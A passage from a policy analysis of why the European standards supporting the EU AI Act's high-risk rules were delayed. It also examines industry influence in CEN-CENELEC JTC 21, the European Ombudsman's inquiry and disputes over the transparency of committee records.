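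Postponing the high-risk rules gave the committee more time, but not much. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, a draft that finished its enquiry at the end of December 2026 would be cited in mid-September 2027, leaving companies less than three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A draft that passes its enquiry could move faster, but EN 18286 had the advantage of a fairly conventional subject.

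### Why the standards were late

Technical novelty explains some of the delay and was the easiest cause to foresee. Bezombes and colleagues had reported in 2023 that robustness metrics were missing, and a committee can't quickly standardise a test that researchers haven't developed. But novelty doesn't explain why a standard on quality management failed its enquiry. Industries have written such standards for decades, and this one doesn't depend on knowing how to measure a neural network's robustness.

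The difficulty of reaching consensus probably matters more. The Joint Research Centre had already reported in 2024 that members had trouble agreeing on the scope of new projects. A preparatory study could not have predicted the result of a vote, but it could have identified subjects where the members were likely to disagree, such as how to handle risks to fundamental rights, which product safety engineers have little experience with. Showing sample clauses to the national standards bodies in 2023 and asking which they would reject would have revealed some of the disputes before anyone had spent two years drafting.

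A **shortage of people** was also foreseeable. JTC 21 had 195 members and observers eligible for a survey in spring 2025. Even if all of them had been drafting, there would have been fewer than six for each of the 35 projects under way in July 2026, and many take part only occasionally. ETUC (2026) told committee officers that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. A study could have compared the number of planned documents with the number of available experts and recommended fewer documents. The October measures may have helped with coordination, but they relied on experts who were already active and added no new ones.

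Changes in the law caused delays that a study could have anticipated only in general terms. JTC 21 worked from a bill for 14 months, then had nine months between the Act's publication and the first deadline. The Commission issued a request based on the final text only after that deadline had passed. Researchers in 2021 could not have known the final wording, but they knew lawmakers would amend the bill and could have marked which of their findings depended on disputed passages. The amendment of July 2026 can't have caused the earlier delays. More probably, the lack of standards contributed to the decision to postpone the rules.

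The European Commission's timetable made all four problems worse. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it was "aware and concerned by the delay" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Act lets it write its own "common specifications" to replace standards it finds inadequate, but at the time it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, its representatives again said the overdue standards were urgent, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. This pressure can speed up drafting, but it can't supply a missing measurement method, and it may lead members to settle for vague wording that nobody objects to.

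### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The failed enquiry shows that national members can block a text they dislike, but critics are more worried about who writes it. Corporate Europe Observatory, the group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and do more to balance the interests represented. It also wants the committees' minutes to be public.

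This matters because the committees make more than technical decisions. In a letter opening the inquiry, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" about how people should design and use high-risk systems. The draft on risk management, for example, sets out methods for determining whether a provider's precautions achieve an acceptable level of risk. Even if each provider chooses the level, the committee influences the result by deciding what the provider has to consider and whom it has to consult.

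CEN-CENELEC reply that their process is open. They say JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, including small businesses, academics and non-governmental organisations. They add that the small drafting group only prepares texts, which then go to the working groups for final comments and to a public enquiry. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

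The European Commission defended the role of industry more directly. It argued that turning legal requirements into specifications requires deep technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also cited the 2025 survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent participants made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The survey only weakly supports that claim. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and ETUC warns that they may not be representative. If just over half of those who answered came from outside industry, and everyone who didn't answer worked in industry, the true share from outside industry would be 38%. That assumption is extreme, but an "independent" expert may also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients.

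The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and ETUC points out that it doesn't have an expert for each of the 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC. It can issue a formal opinion on a draft, but calls this right "nice to have" with "limited teeth". It receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standardisation work, of which AI is only a part. A large technology company can afford to have several people follow one draft in several countries.

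The argument about expertise holds for some decisions but not others. Engineers at a forklift company know how fast the brakes respond and which tests a laboratory can run, and a committee without them would write worse procedures. But this knowledge doesn't qualify them to decide how many workers a detector may miss. The workers have at least as good a claim to a say in that decision, and the company has a financial interest in it.

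The Commission is also unlikely to correct the committee's choice. It says it can check whether a standard satisfies the law but can't interfere with the technical content if it does. The Act requires an acceptable level of risk without defining one, so many different choices could satisfy it. The European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, but only on the grounds that it doesn't entirely meet the law's requirements, so the lack of a definition limits them too.

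Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced two days later that she had found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more of it (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

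Her finding that the Commission did its job properly does not settle the dispute about industry, because it doesn't mean that the committee is balanced. She examined the Commission's conduct, whereas CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The rules may also change, because the Commission proposed a reform of European standard-setting in October 2026.

The law is also unclear on which standardisation documents the public has a right to see. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards that form part of EU law. As Anjinho noted in April in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the court did not decide whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because a draft has no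 legal effect and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission also says it doesn't know whom the experts work for, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them.

This secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the preparatory studies influenced the standards. Outsiders can compare a study with a published standard but can't see the discussions in between. If a draft included a test with crouching workers and the final version did not, outsiders could not tell whether the members had found a better test, run out of time or given in to a manufacturer.
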